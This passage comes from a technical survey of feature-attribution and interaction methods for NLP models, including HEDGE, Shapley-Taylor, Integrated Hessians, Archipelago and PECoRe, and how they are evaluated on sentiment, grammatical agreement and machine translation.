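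They remove the dependence on nearby words by averaging over many possible neighbours. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", their method has a language model write other words around "very", then masks "very" and records how far the model score falls. The phrase's score is the average fall:

score(p) = average over contexts c of [ f(c with p) − f(c with p masked) ]

In their experiments, they replaced the ten nearest words and drew 20 samples. They call this version sampling and occlusion. Another version uses the same sampled contexts in contextual decomposition.

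The table gives the correlation between phrase scores and people's ratings of how positive each phrase is. GradSHAP, which combines integrated gradients with SHAP, scores only single words.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Occlusion | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Running the model on the phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Contextual decomposition with sampled contexts | 0.60 | 0.57 |
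| Occlusion with sampled contexts | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Sampling greatly improved both methods on BERT. On the LSTM, it barely outperformed running the model on the phrase alone, which takes much less computation. GradSHAP matched one of the two sampling methods on BERT, although it cannot represent interactions.

Averaging also makes the score describe the phrase's typical effect in sentences the language model might write. Jin and colleagues accept that the score therefore describes the classifier's average behaviour. "Good" would get a high score even in "not good". Readers can see the effect of the negation by comparing that score with the low score for the whole phrase, so the method needs to show scores for phrases of several sizes together.

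### Hierarchical explanations

A hierarchical explanation arranges such scores in a tree, with the whole text at the top and single words at the bottom. Jin and colleagues mostly took their trees from a grammatical analysis. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) builds the tree from the model's behaviour. Its method, HEDGE, works with any classifier. It measures the interaction between the words on either side of each possible cutting point, cuts the text where the interaction is weakest, and repeats this within the pieces until only single words remain. To score a piece, HEDGE runs the classifier with padding in place of all the other words, then subtracts the highest output for any other class from the output for the predicted class.

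One example in the HEDGE paper is the negative review "a waste of good performance". LIME marks "waste" and contextual decomposition marks "waste of", while the highest-scoring piece in the HEDGE tree is "waste of good". The tree thus shows how the favourable word "good" combines with "waste of". For another review, the tree for BERT contains the important phrase "not a bad", while the tree for an LSTM shows that "bad" led the LSTM to misclassify the review.

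Chen and colleagues deleted the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured the fall in the predicted probability. For BERT on one-sentence film reviews, the fall was 0.479 with HEDGE and 0.464 with occlusion. This comparison barely tests the tree, because the word scores come from its lowest level, where the classifier receives one word at a time. To test phrases more directly, they took the highest-scoring piece of each review and scattered its words among the review's other words. BERT's probability fell by 0.124 on average, but the LSTM's fell by only 0.020, so the LSTM hardly depended on those words staying together.

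They also asked nine people to guess the LSTM's predictions on 100 longer reviews from explanations of at most five words. The guesses matched the predictions for 89% of the reviews with HEDGE, 85% with LIME and 56% with a common version of SHAP. LIME came close to HEDGE without using phrases, as expected for reviews where single words often reveal the opinion. With HEDGE explanations of BERT, the more accurate classifier, only 75% of guesses matched.

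### Interaction indices

An interaction index gives numbers to single words and to pairs. The Shapley–Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues needs the model score for any subset of the words. A single word's score is its effect when added to the empty text. For a pair, one puts all the words in random order and calculates the four-case interaction with only the words that come before both of them present. If S stands for those earlier words, the score is

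average over orders of [ f(S, i, j) − f(S, i) − f(S, j) + f(S) ]

The scores for words and pairs add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full and empty texts. An interaction among three words has no score of its own, so the index divides it equally among their pairs. If the interaction adds c to the output, each of the three pairs gets c/3. An older index, the Shapley interaction index, gives each pair c/2, so the three shares add up to 1.5c instead of c.

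Dhamdhere and colleagues tried the index on a film-review classifier. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the negation accounted for 0.78 of the total change in score. Less predictably, "crisp" interacted strongly with "A" in a review that opened with "A crisp psychological drama". They attribute this to opinion words counting for more at the start of a review. In a model that answers questions about a paragraph, they found an interaction between "percentage" in the question and "percent" in the paragraph.

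Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) describe in *Explaining Explanations*, works on gradients. The integrated gradients score of word i is itself a function of the input, so one can apply integrated gradients to it and ask how much word j contributed to that score. For two different features, this gives

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

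where x′ is the baseline input. To get usable second derivatives from a ReLU network, the authors replace each ReLU with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, without retraining the network. They applied the method to two classifiers reading "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT correctly called the sentence positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network called it negative and had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

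The table applies both indices to the "not good" numbers. Integrated Hessians also needs scores for partly present words, so the calculation assumes the simplest smooth function through the four known scores: f = 2g − 0.5n − 3gn, where g and n go from 0 (absent) to 1 (present).

| Method | "good" | "not" | Pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor index | 2 | −0.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.25 | −1.25 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

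The Shapley–Taylor index credits each word with the effect it has on its own and assigns the whole interaction to the pair. Integrated Hessians assigns half of the interaction to the pair and a quarter to each word, so "not" seems to lower the score by 1.25 on its own, when its effect alone is to lower the score by only 0.5. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) shows the same problem with the function x₁ + x₁x₂². Here x₂ has no effect without x₁, yet Integrated Hessians credits x₂ alone with 4/9 of the interaction.

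Their own method measures how much each of the other words changes a given word's attribution. In "not good", for example, "not" lowers the Shapley value of "good" by 1.5. The procedure works with any attribution method. With gradient-based methods, the effect of "not" on the score for "good" can differ from the effect of "good" on the score for "not".

### Archipelago

Tsang and colleagues argue that interaction scores are hard to interpret, and illustrate this with "bad" and "awful". Suppose each word lowers a review's score by 2 when alone, and the two together lower it by 3. The interaction is −3 + 2 + 2 = +1, which is positive because the second word lowers the score by less than it would alone. A heatmap of interactions would therefore show the pair in the colour for positive sentiment, even though both words are negative.

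Their method, Archipelago, first looks for pairs with strong interactions and merges pairs that share a word, so that every word ends up in exactly one set. It then scores each set I against a blank context:

score(I) = f(only the words in I, all others blank) − f(all words blank)

"Bad" and "awful" together get −3, and "not good" gets −1.5, as a reader would expect. The score doesn't show how much of the effect came from interaction, so Archipelago marks the interacting words with arrows.

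The paper compares phrase scores for BERT with people's ratings of the same phrases, using only the highest and lowest tenth of each method's scores. The correlation was 0.84 for Archipelago, 0.79 for occlusion with sampled contexts, and 0.74 for integrated gradients. It was only 0.29 for the Shapley–Taylor index, 0.13 for Integrated Hessians and −0.02 for the Shapley interaction index. On this test, single-word scores did far better than pair indices. Pair indices are therefore a poor choice for showing users what a phrase contributed. The low correlations don't make the indices inaccurate, since people rated how positive the phrases were and the indices measure something else.

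Tsang and colleagues also tested whether Archipelago finds the right pairs, using four invented functions with known interactions. It ranked every interacting pair above every non-interacting pair. Several other methods did no better than guessing on three of the functions, but Tsang and colleagues had designed those functions around the two contexts that Archipelago checks.

### Cost and long inputs

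A text of n words has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of words and 2ⁿ subsets, so a 40-word text has 780 pairs and a 1,000-word text has 499,500. For the 40-word text, measuring each pair's interaction with all other words in place takes 821 runs of the model: one for the full text, 40 with one word missing and 780 with two missing. Computing the exact Shapley–Taylor index requires running the model on every subset, which is infeasible even for 40 words.

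Most methods therefore skip part of the computation. Dhamdhere and colleagues first used integrated gradients to choose a few influential words, then studied only the pairs among those. This can miss strong interactions. Janizek and colleagues describe a network that gives a high output when exactly one of two features is on. When both are on, integrated gradients gives each a score of zero, so choosing features by those scores would discard the pair that determines the output.

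Chen and colleagues save time by considering only neighbouring pieces when they calculate an interaction. Jin and colleagues provide some support for this, as they found that sampling words beyond a certain distance did not improve their scores further. But both studies mostly concerned film reviews. When a model compares a question with a paragraph, or a source sentence with its translation, the words that interact can be far apart.

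Integrated Hessians scores all pairs of features through backpropagation, which graphics processors can run in parallel. For a small network with 500 features, Janizek and colleagues estimated that even a rough, sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would take about 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs, far longer than Integrated Hessians. Integrated Hessians was slower than the alternatives when there were only a few features.

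Newer methods assume that only a few of the possible interactions matter. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) run the model on texts with carefully chosen sets of words masked, then use techniques from error-correcting codes to work out which interactions produced the outputs. They report that this works for inputs of about 1,000 parts, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. On long inputs, the interactions reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% better than single-feature scores did.

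SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it exploits a pattern: when a large group of words interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too. It fits decision trees to the model's outputs on masked texts and extracts the interactions from the trees. Both papers measure accuracy by how well the interactions reproduce outputs for masked texts, so the results depend on how the model responds to masking.

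### Models with a known grammar

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested interaction methods on small networks that had to learn a known rule. One network learned to distinguish strings of correctly nested round and square brackets from strings that differed from them by a single bracket. It classified every training and test string correctly, so it had very probably learned which brackets belong together. A faithful method should therefore give matching brackets the strongest interaction.

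The table shows how highly each method ranked the right partner, where 1 means always first and about 0.5 is guessing. The bracket columns differ in what replaced a missing bracket: a zero vector, brackets sampled from strings that fit the remaining ones, or a bracket of the other type. The last column shows results for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on judging whether English sentences are acceptable. In that column, the right partner is the word on which a given word depends grammatically, and zero vectors replaced missing words.

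| Method | Brackets: zero | Brackets: sampled | Brackets: other type | English: zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting both at once | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.56 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.58 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | – | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Archipelago | 0.47 | – | 0.53 | – |

What replaced a symbol mattered more than which of the two Shapley indices was used. Both indices scored close to chance when the replacements were zero vectors, and perfectly when they were the other type of bracket. In a simpler language, where the first two symbols had to be identical, changing the replacements reversed the ranking of Archipelago and Integrated Hessians. With replacements from correct strings, Archipelago scored 0.24 and Integrated Hessians 1.00. With replacements from wrong strings, Archipelago scored 1.00 and Integrated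 Hessians 0.31.

Deleting two words at once measures their joint effect without subtracting their separate effects, so it isn't an interaction score. It still did nearly as well as the Shapley indices on brackets, and with padding tokens it had the best result on English, 0.76. The extra calculation helped little or not at all in finding which words belong together in this experiment.

The English results are also harder to interpret. Jumelet and Zuidema could only use sentences of at most 14 tokens, because computing exact Shapley indices for 14 tokens requires 16,384 subsets. A score of 0.75 could mean that the methods miss some of the model's interactions, or that the model relies less on grammatical dependencies than linguists would expect. The rule for brackets removes this ambiguity, but the replacement that works best for brackets has no obvious equivalent for English words.

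### Pairs across two texts

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, studied a network that calculates a similarity eᵢⱼ between each premise word i and each word j in the other sentence, and uses these similarities as attention. They took the derivative of the decision's score with respect to each similarity:

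saliency(i, j) = |∂S/∂eᵢⱼ|

The result is a grid with one number for each pair of words across the two sentences. It shows which links the decision is sensitive to.

The premise "A kid is playing in the garden" contradicts "A kid is taking a nap in the garden" and implies "A kid is having fun in the garden". The attention weights looked much the same for both pairs, but the saliency grids differed. The link between "is playing" and "taking a nap" stood out for the contradiction, and the link between "kid is playing" and "is having fun" stood out for the implication.

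Ghaeini and colleagues also tested a small and a large version of the network on whether "Mary ordered a book from amazon" contradicts "A man ordered a book". Only the large version answered correctly. Their attention weights were similar, but the small version was most sensitive to the link between the two uses of "ordered", and the large one to the link between "Mary" and "man". These examples are striking, but the paper includes no test over many sentences. Each score is also only a gradient and concerns hidden states rather than the words alone.

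A translation judge would need this kind of grid, because it could link "cat" to *Hund*. The matching units are often longer than a word, as in Sun's fact-checking example. Sun's thesis distinguishes scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of spans. One of the papers it includes, *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2025), compares the three on natural language inference (SNLI) and fact-checking (FEVER). Each kind did well on different measures of quality, so adding pairs did not improve explanations in every respect.

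### How people read highlighted words

Readers can misread a heatmap even when its scores are accurate. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed people sentences with coloured words and asked how important a particular word had been to the model. The colour indicated the answer, but people's ratings also depended on irrelevant properties such as the word's length. Adjusting the colours to compensate, or showing a bar chart instead of a heatmap, reduced some of these distortions.

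In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) again asked for importance ratings and found that a word's rating changed with the colouring of its neighbours. The effect depended on whether the neighbour was on the left or right, and on whether the two words formed a common phrase or were unrelated. The researchers question whether heatmaps should show scores for single words at all.

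## Tests where the deciding words are known: grammatical agreement and producing translations

The verb in "the children with the telescope are home" is plural because "children" is plural. Grammar determines which word a model should rely on, so researchers can check an attribution without collecting human ratings or planting artificial tokens. They can check attributions for translation in a similar way, since most words in a translation correspond to particular words in the source.

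### Stitched documents and verb agreement

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) ran the same attribution methods on two kinds of task. In the first, short separate clues are enough. They trained networks to sort newsgroup messages by topic, shuffled the sentences of the test messages, and joined every ten sentences into a "hybrid" document. If the network classifies a hybrid as "electronics", a method scores a hit when the word it ranks highest comes from an electronics message.

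They preferred this to comparing heatmaps with words people had marked. The surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in electronics messages, so a network probably learns it as a clue. Relevance propagation marked the name, but the human annotator did not.

In the second task, a network reads a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. A method scores a hit when the word it ranks highest is the verb's subject. Finding the subject can require reading the whole sentence. After "the children in the green house said that the big telescope", the verb must be singular, but if "who broke" replaces "said that", the verb must be plural.

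The table gives the share of hits, from the worst network to the best. The agreement column counts only sentences where the network predicted the right number. DeepLIFT resembles relevance propagation but passes back differences from a baseline input. LIMSSE, a variant of LIME introduced in the same paper, samples random stretches of one to six consecutive words instead of deleting words at random.

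| Method | Newsgroup topics | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.25–0.79 | 0.19–0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59–0.89 | 0.56–0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.60–0.89 | 0.78–0.90 |
| Occlusion with a zero vector | 0.60–0.82 | 0.85–0.91 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.79–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.78–0.89 | 0.85–0.91 |
| LIMSSE | 0.83–0.89 | 0.62–0.67 |
| Always the word before the verb | – | 0.66–0.67 |
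| Random word | 0.19–0.22 | 0.27 |

LIMSSE is the best method on topic classification, but on grammatical agreement it does no better than always choosing the word before the verb. Its samples contain at most six words, so it can't detect an effect that depends on words further apart. In one long sentence, it marked every singular noun, whatever its role.

LIMSSE fails here because its samples are short, not because it scores words one at a time. Occlusion, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT also give each word a single score, but they usually found the subject because they measure each word with the rest of the sentence in place. Single-word scores can therefore locate the deciding word even when other words determine which one it is, but they don't show what made it decisive. In the telescope sentences, a perfect single-word method would move the highlight from "telescope" to "children"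 without showing that "who broke" was the reason.

When the networks predicted the wrong number, the word that relevance propagation ranked highest was a noun of the predicted number only 52% to 63% of the time. In the other cases, either the method failed or the network used a different clue. Poerner and colleagues mention "few", which is a reasonable sign of a plural but isn't a noun.

The gradient norm did worst here. Most of these networks were recurrent. In the shortcut tests of Bastings and colleagues, the norm often missed one of two planted tokens on an LSTM, which is also a recurrent network.

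### Agreement in language models

A language model's next-word prediction depends on several things at once. After "At the polling station people", the word "vote" fits both because "people" is plural and because voting happens at polling stations, so an attribution for "vote" mixes the two. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, isolated agreement by replacing the model's last layer with one trained to predict only number (singular or plural) or only gender (masculine or feminine). They left the rest of the model unchanged.

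They divided the nouns before the predicted word into cues, which match it in number or gender, and attractors, which don't. An attribution passes if the highest-scoring noun is a cue when the model predicts correctly, or an attractor when it predicts wrongly. The table shows the share of passes for two of their three network designs. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 30 copies of the input with random noise added.

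| | Verb number: natural text | Verb number: constructed | Pronoun gender: natural text | Pronoun gender: constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient times input | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Transformer, gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
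| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Gradient times input on the LSTM does worse than guessing, which passes about half the time. Averaging many gradients helps a great deal, whether they are taken at noisy copies of the input or at points on a path from a baseline to the input.

This test is easier than the one Poerner and colleagues used, because any noun with the right number counts as a cue. In one sentence beginning "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", the model correctly predicted a singular verb. All three methods passed, even though they gave their highest score to a singular noun that was not the subject. The model may have relied on that noun, but passing the test does not show whether the model had identified the subject.

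Ding and Koehn also checked whether scores stay stable when words are swapped for others of the same gender. Replacing "nun" with "woman" and "son" with "boy", for example, should hardly change the pattern of scores. For the LSTM, SmoothGrad passed more often than integrated gradients on the constructed sentences, but its scores were less stable, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.56, compared with 0.70 to 0.80 for integrated gradients.

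A further check compared the saliency scores for each model with those for a smaller model trained to imitate it. With SmoothGrad, the correlations were 0.57 to 0.69 for the transformer and 0.07 to 0.45 for the LSTM. Low correlations are weak evidence against the method, since the smaller model can learn to produce the same answers in a different way.

### One attribution for every output word

A translation model produces its output word by word. The probability of a translation y of a source sentence x is

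P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_N | y₁, …, y_{N−1}, x)

Each factor is a separate prediction with its own attribution, and depends on the source and the words already produced. In *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, He, Tu and colleagues (2019) applied integrated gradients to every factor, with zero vectors as the baseline. For M source words and N output words, this gives an M × N grid of scores, much like the one Ghaeini and colleagues computed for natural language inference. He, Tu and colleagues then added up each source word's row to get its importance score.

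They then blanked out the most important source words and measured the fall in BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Blanking five words per sentence cut the transformer's BLEU by 55% in Chinese-to-English translation. Choosing the words by integrated gradients lowered BLEU by about one point more than choosing them by attention weights, and by over four points more than choosing at random.

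He and colleagues also compared integrated gradients with occlusion, which scored each word by the change in BLEU when that word alone was blanked. Occlusion did better when the test blanked one word, as expected, because that test repeats occlusion's own measurement. Integrated gradients did better when two or more words were blanked, even though occlusion had the advantage of using the reference translation. They conclude that the effects of removing single words don't generalise well to removing several. Interactions between source words would produce this result, but they did not measure any.

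Adding up rows gives more weight to source words that produce several output words. These words made up 8.7% of the Chinese text and received 14.6% of the importance. A word that the model failed to translate should receive little importance. To test this, ten annotators marked 553 untranslated words in 500 Chinese sentences. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged words that were untranslated with the share of untranslated words that were flagged.

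| Source words flagged | Attention | Occlusion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring 5% | 0.058 | 0.154 | 0.248 |
| Lowest-scoring 10% | 0.077 | 0.170 | 0.316 |
| Lowest-scoring 15% | 0.119 | 0.192 | 0.342 |

These scores are low, but the method can at least point to an omission, which a heatmap over the translation cannot.

Their example sentence is "It has always taken place", translated as "Elle a toujours eu lieu". The grid has no rows for the French words already produced, so it can't show how far "lieu" depended on "eu", the other half of the idiom. It also can't explain "Elle". French uses "elle" for feminine nouns and "il" for masculine ones, and the English sentence doesn't include the noun that "it" refers to, so the reason for choosing "elle" would have to be in an earlier sentence.

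### Why this word and not that one

An ordinary attribution for "elle" answers a broad question, because the model had to choose a pronoun, a singular one and a feminine one. Contrastive attribution, which Yin and Neubig introduced in 2022, narrows the question by explaining the difference between two output words:

score(word) = effect on "elle" − effect on "il"

Suppose a speaker says "I loathe that song" and somebody later asks "How does it haunt you?" The French word for "song", *chanson*, is feminine, so the translation of "it" should be "elle". The effects below are invented.

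| Input word | Effect on "elle" | Effect on "il" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "it" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "song" | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The ordinary attribution for "elle" gives "it" the highest score, because "it" makes a pronoun likely. Contrasting "elle" with the other pronoun removes everything that favours both equally and leaves "song". With gradients, this needs only one backward pass, from the difference between the two output scores.

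The choice of alternative word determines what a contrastive explanation shows. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of choosing "meowing" over "screaming" after "The cat is", which depends on meaning because both words are grammatical. Contrasting "meowing" with "meow" would bring out grammar instead. A model that scores a finished translation outputs only a number, so there is no alternative word to subtract.

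### PECoRe: tracing a pronoun to an earlier sentence

Most tests of this kind start from a word the experimenter already knows is interesting. Sarti and colleagues developed a two-stage procedure, PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance), to find such words automatically.

The first stage looks for output words that depend on earlier sentences. The model translates the current sentence with the earlier sentences available, giving "Comment peut-elle vous hanter ?" The procedure then removes the earlier sentences and makes the model go through the same French words again, recording its probabilities at each position. Because the preceding French words are the same in both runs, only the earlier sentences can cause a difference. The measure that worked best overall is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a sum over every word v that the model could produce at that position:

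D = Σ_v P_with(v) × ln [ P_with(v) / P_without(v) ]

Suppose "elle" and "il" are the only candidates. Their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 with the earlier sentences, and 0.2 and 0.8 without them. Then D = 0.9 × ln 4.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.125 = 1.15. At a position where the earlier sentences only change the probabilities from 0.85 and 0.15 to 0.9 and 0.1, D is about 0.01. The procedure keeps words whose D is well above the sentence average, here "elle".

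The second stage asks which earlier words caused the change. It takes the gradient of D with respect to each earlier word's embedding and uses the length of that gradient as the score. The probabilities without context don't depend on the earlier words, so the gradient works out as

∇D = Σ_v ln [ P_with(v) / P_without(v) ] × ∇P_with(v)

In the example, "elle" has a weight of +1.50 and "il" has a weight of −2.08. An earlier word gets a high score if changing it would shift probability between the two pronouns, so nobody has to specify the alternative to get the contrast. The result pairs an earlier word with a pronoun, such as "song" with "elle".

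Sarti and colleagues trained three models further to use context, then compared such pairs with human annotations of English–French translations. The largest bilingual model chose the right pronoun in 83% of test translations, but it needed the earlier sentences to do so in only 58%. In the remaining 25%, its default choice, such as the masculine, happened to be correct, so a correct pronoun is poor evidence that a model used the context.

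The total share of gradient on the earlier sentences poorly predicted which output words depended on them. Attention performed well when the researchers picked the best head for each data set and supplied the right output words, but its performance dropped the most when PECoRe had to find those words itself. Some of PECoRe's apparent errors were reasonable. For example, it marked "vous" and "toi", the formal and informal words for "you", which do depend on earlier sentences, but the annotators had marked only gendered pronouns.

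On unannotated Wikipedia text, the pairs pointed to causes of translation mistakes. One model used the feminine "elles" for a king and a woman travelling together, where French requires the masculine, and PECoRe traced the pronoun to "a mob of market women" in the previous sentence. Another model translated the sports result "26-00" as "26:00", which PECoRe linked to a starting time of "10:00". Changing the time in the earlier sentence would test that explanation. The first stage removes all the earlier text together, so it detects joint effects, but the second stage again scores words individually.

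### Teaching a student with attribution maps

If an attribution captures how a model translates, it might help another model translate the same way. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues tested this idea on eight attribution methods in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (March 2026). For each sentence pair, they extracted a grid of scores from a trained "teacher" model and combined it with the attention scores of an untrained "student", which then learned from 220,000 pairs. Multiplying the two sets of scores worked best. The table shows the student's BLEU for selected methods, with grids from a teacher of about 74 million parameters.

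| Grid supplied | German–English | French–English | Arabic–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 |
| Gradient norm | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 |

Value zeroing removes one token's contribution through attention and measures how much another token's hidden state changes. With the larger mBART model as teacher, value zeroing still performed best, but attention lowered BLEU on German in three of the four ways of combining the scores.

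These students could not be used as translators, because the researchers computed the grids from the reference translation and supplied them during testing too, which gave the student information about the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and use the figures only to rank methods. Even the ranking is open to doubt, because a grid that reveals more of the reference will raise BLEU whether or not it is faithful to the teacher.

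Unexpectedly, the grid helped when added to the encoder, where source words attend to each other, even though it links source words to translated words. Adding it to the cross-attention, where translated words attend to source words, mostly lowered scores, by as much as 27 points. The authors' main hypothesis is that the student's output drifts away from the reference, so the columns of the grid no longer match the words in that output.

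They also trained a separate transformer to reproduce the grids. The better it could reproduce a method's grids, the more those grids helped the student. The test may therefore give higher scores to attributions that a transformer can easily learn, which would favour those made from attention.

### Finding the attention heads that use context

Maka, Semerci and colleagues (September 2026) scored attention heads instead of words in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. For each head, they asked whether translation would improve if the head attended more from an ambiguous word to the word that resolves it, such as from a German pronoun to its noun. They tested this by forcing 99% of the head's attention onto that link. They then measured the change in how accurately the model chose among versions of a translation that differed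 in one word.

A language model with 9 billion parameters has 1,344 heads, and with ten kinds of link that makes 13,440 experiments. To find the promising ones, they took the gradient of a contrastive loss with respect to the attention weights themselves:

loss = max(0, highest probability of a wrong word − probability of the right word)

The loss is zero when the model already prefers the right word, so only its mistakes contribute to it. They ranked all combinations of head and link by this gradient and ran the full experiment on the top 3%. On a test of German pronouns, this cut the estimated computing time for the 9-billion-parameter model from 5,824 hours to 175.

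The study also compares contrastive with ordinary attribution. Average precision measures how well a ranking puts the useful combinations first, with a maximum of 1. The contrastive loss scored between 0.45 and 0.68 in seven settings. A loss using only the right word's probability scored below 0.04 in six of them. Five other contrastive losses scored between 0.26 and 0.66, so most of the improvement came from including the rival word rather than from the exact formula.

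Maka and colleagues used the shortcut to examine 50 combinations of model, language and type of ambiguity, covering four models and translations from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. For some heads, paying more attention to any of several links improved accuracy. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, strengthening the best of four selected links raised accuracy on German pronouns by 3.6 percentage points, from 83.1%.

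Other heads already attended strongly to the right word but made no measurable difference. The researchers examined two of these heads closely and found that even cutting that attention to 1% didn't significantly lower accuracy. They suspect that other heads do the same job. Testing one head at a time can't reveal such overlap, just as deleting "superb" has no effect on a classifier that also responds to "wonderful".

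The gradients were reliable only on average. For single sentences, a gradient could change sign as the researchers varied the strength of a link, so a favourable average doesn't justify using a gradient to explain a single translation. The method also needs data with the ambiguous word marked and, for most of the links, the word that resolves it. For formal and informal "you" and for noun endings, the resolving word wasn't marked, and none of the changes in accuracy were statistically significant.

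## Finding translation errors from a sentence score

Marking every wrong word in a translation takes bilingual experts a long time, so models that look for errors word by word have few examples to learn from. Fomicheva and colleagues tried to do without such examples by training a model to score whole translations, then using feature attribution to find the words behind a low score. The model does *quality estimation*, which means predicting how good a translation is from the source and the translation, without a reference translation. *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling* (2018) had already inferred labels for single words from a model trained only on labelled sentences, but for texts in one language.

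### The argument

People judge a translation largely by its errors, so Fomicheva and colleagues suppose that a model that predicts these judgements well also relies on the errors. If it does, the words with the highest attribution scores should be the errors.

They say that clues in text classification are "typically" separate and can "often" be considered independently, which allows for exceptions such as "not good", but they state without qualification that translation errors depend on context. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) likewise describes quality estimation as a task that requires models to consider interactions between the source and the translation.

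From this, Fomicheva and colleagues conclude that attribution to the input tokens or their embeddings "can hardly succeed" in detecting translation errors, because an embedding contains no information about the other words. They therefore score hidden states, which contain that information. Their conclusion about method could be false even if the claim about translation is true, so each needs its own evidence.

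### What makes a word an error

In the example with *Hund* and "cat", the source word decided whether the translation was right. The invented examples below add other cases.

| Source | Translation | What reveals the error |
|---|---|---|
| *Der Hund schläft.* | The dog is eating. | The source verb, which means "sleeps" |
| *Die Hunde bellen.* | The dogs barks. | The other words of the translation |
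| *Die Bank war alt.* | The bank was old. | An earlier sentence about a park |
| *Der Hund schläft nicht.* | The dog is sleeping. | A source word with no counterpart |

"The dogs barks" is wrong whatever the source is, but the English alone doesn't show whether to change "dogs" or "barks". The German source has the plural *Hunde*, so "barks" is the error. The German word *Bank* can mean a bank or a bench, and nothing in its sentence shows which, so a model that receives one sentence at a time, as this one does, can only guess.

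The last translation leaves out *nicht* ("not"), and an editor would correct it by inserting a word and leaving the others unchanged. Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2021) explain in *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task* that some systems therefore label source words too, to mark what the translation got wrong or left out. Fomicheva and colleagues evaluated only the scores of translated words, so their results don't show how well omissions can be found.

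Some errors can be recognized from a single word. "Sleping" is wrong in almost any English translation, and so is a German verb left untranslated. The unhedged claim about translation is slightly too strong, although most of the errors in the table fit it.

### A model trained on sentence scores

The data consist of machine translations into English from Romanian, Estonian and Nepali, with 1,000 test sentences for each language. Raters gave each translation a quality score from 0 to 100. Separately, professional translators corrected the translations, and a program aligned the two versions to find the words the translators had changed, which count as the errors. The labels are rough, because a small slip gets the same label as a reversed meaning and because translators sometimes change words that are not wrong.

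The model is based on XLM-R, a relative of BERT trained on text in many languages. It reads the source and the translation as one sequence, with a separator token between them. After 12 layers, a small network predicts the translation's quality from the hidden state of a special token at the start. Training used only the raters' scores for whole sentences. The predicted scores correlated with the actual ones at 0.84 for Romanian and 0.66 for both Estonian and Nepali.

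To score hidden states, one cuts the network after some layer l and treats the part above the cut as the model:

f(x) = g_l(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

Here f(x) is the predicted quality, hᵢ is the hidden state at position i after layer l, and g_l is the part of the model above the cut. A position's score describes how the prediction depends on what the upper layers receive from that position. Integrated gradients works as before, except that its path runs from zero vectors to the actual hidden states. If the cut is below the first layer, the features are the embeddings, so attribution to the input is a special case.

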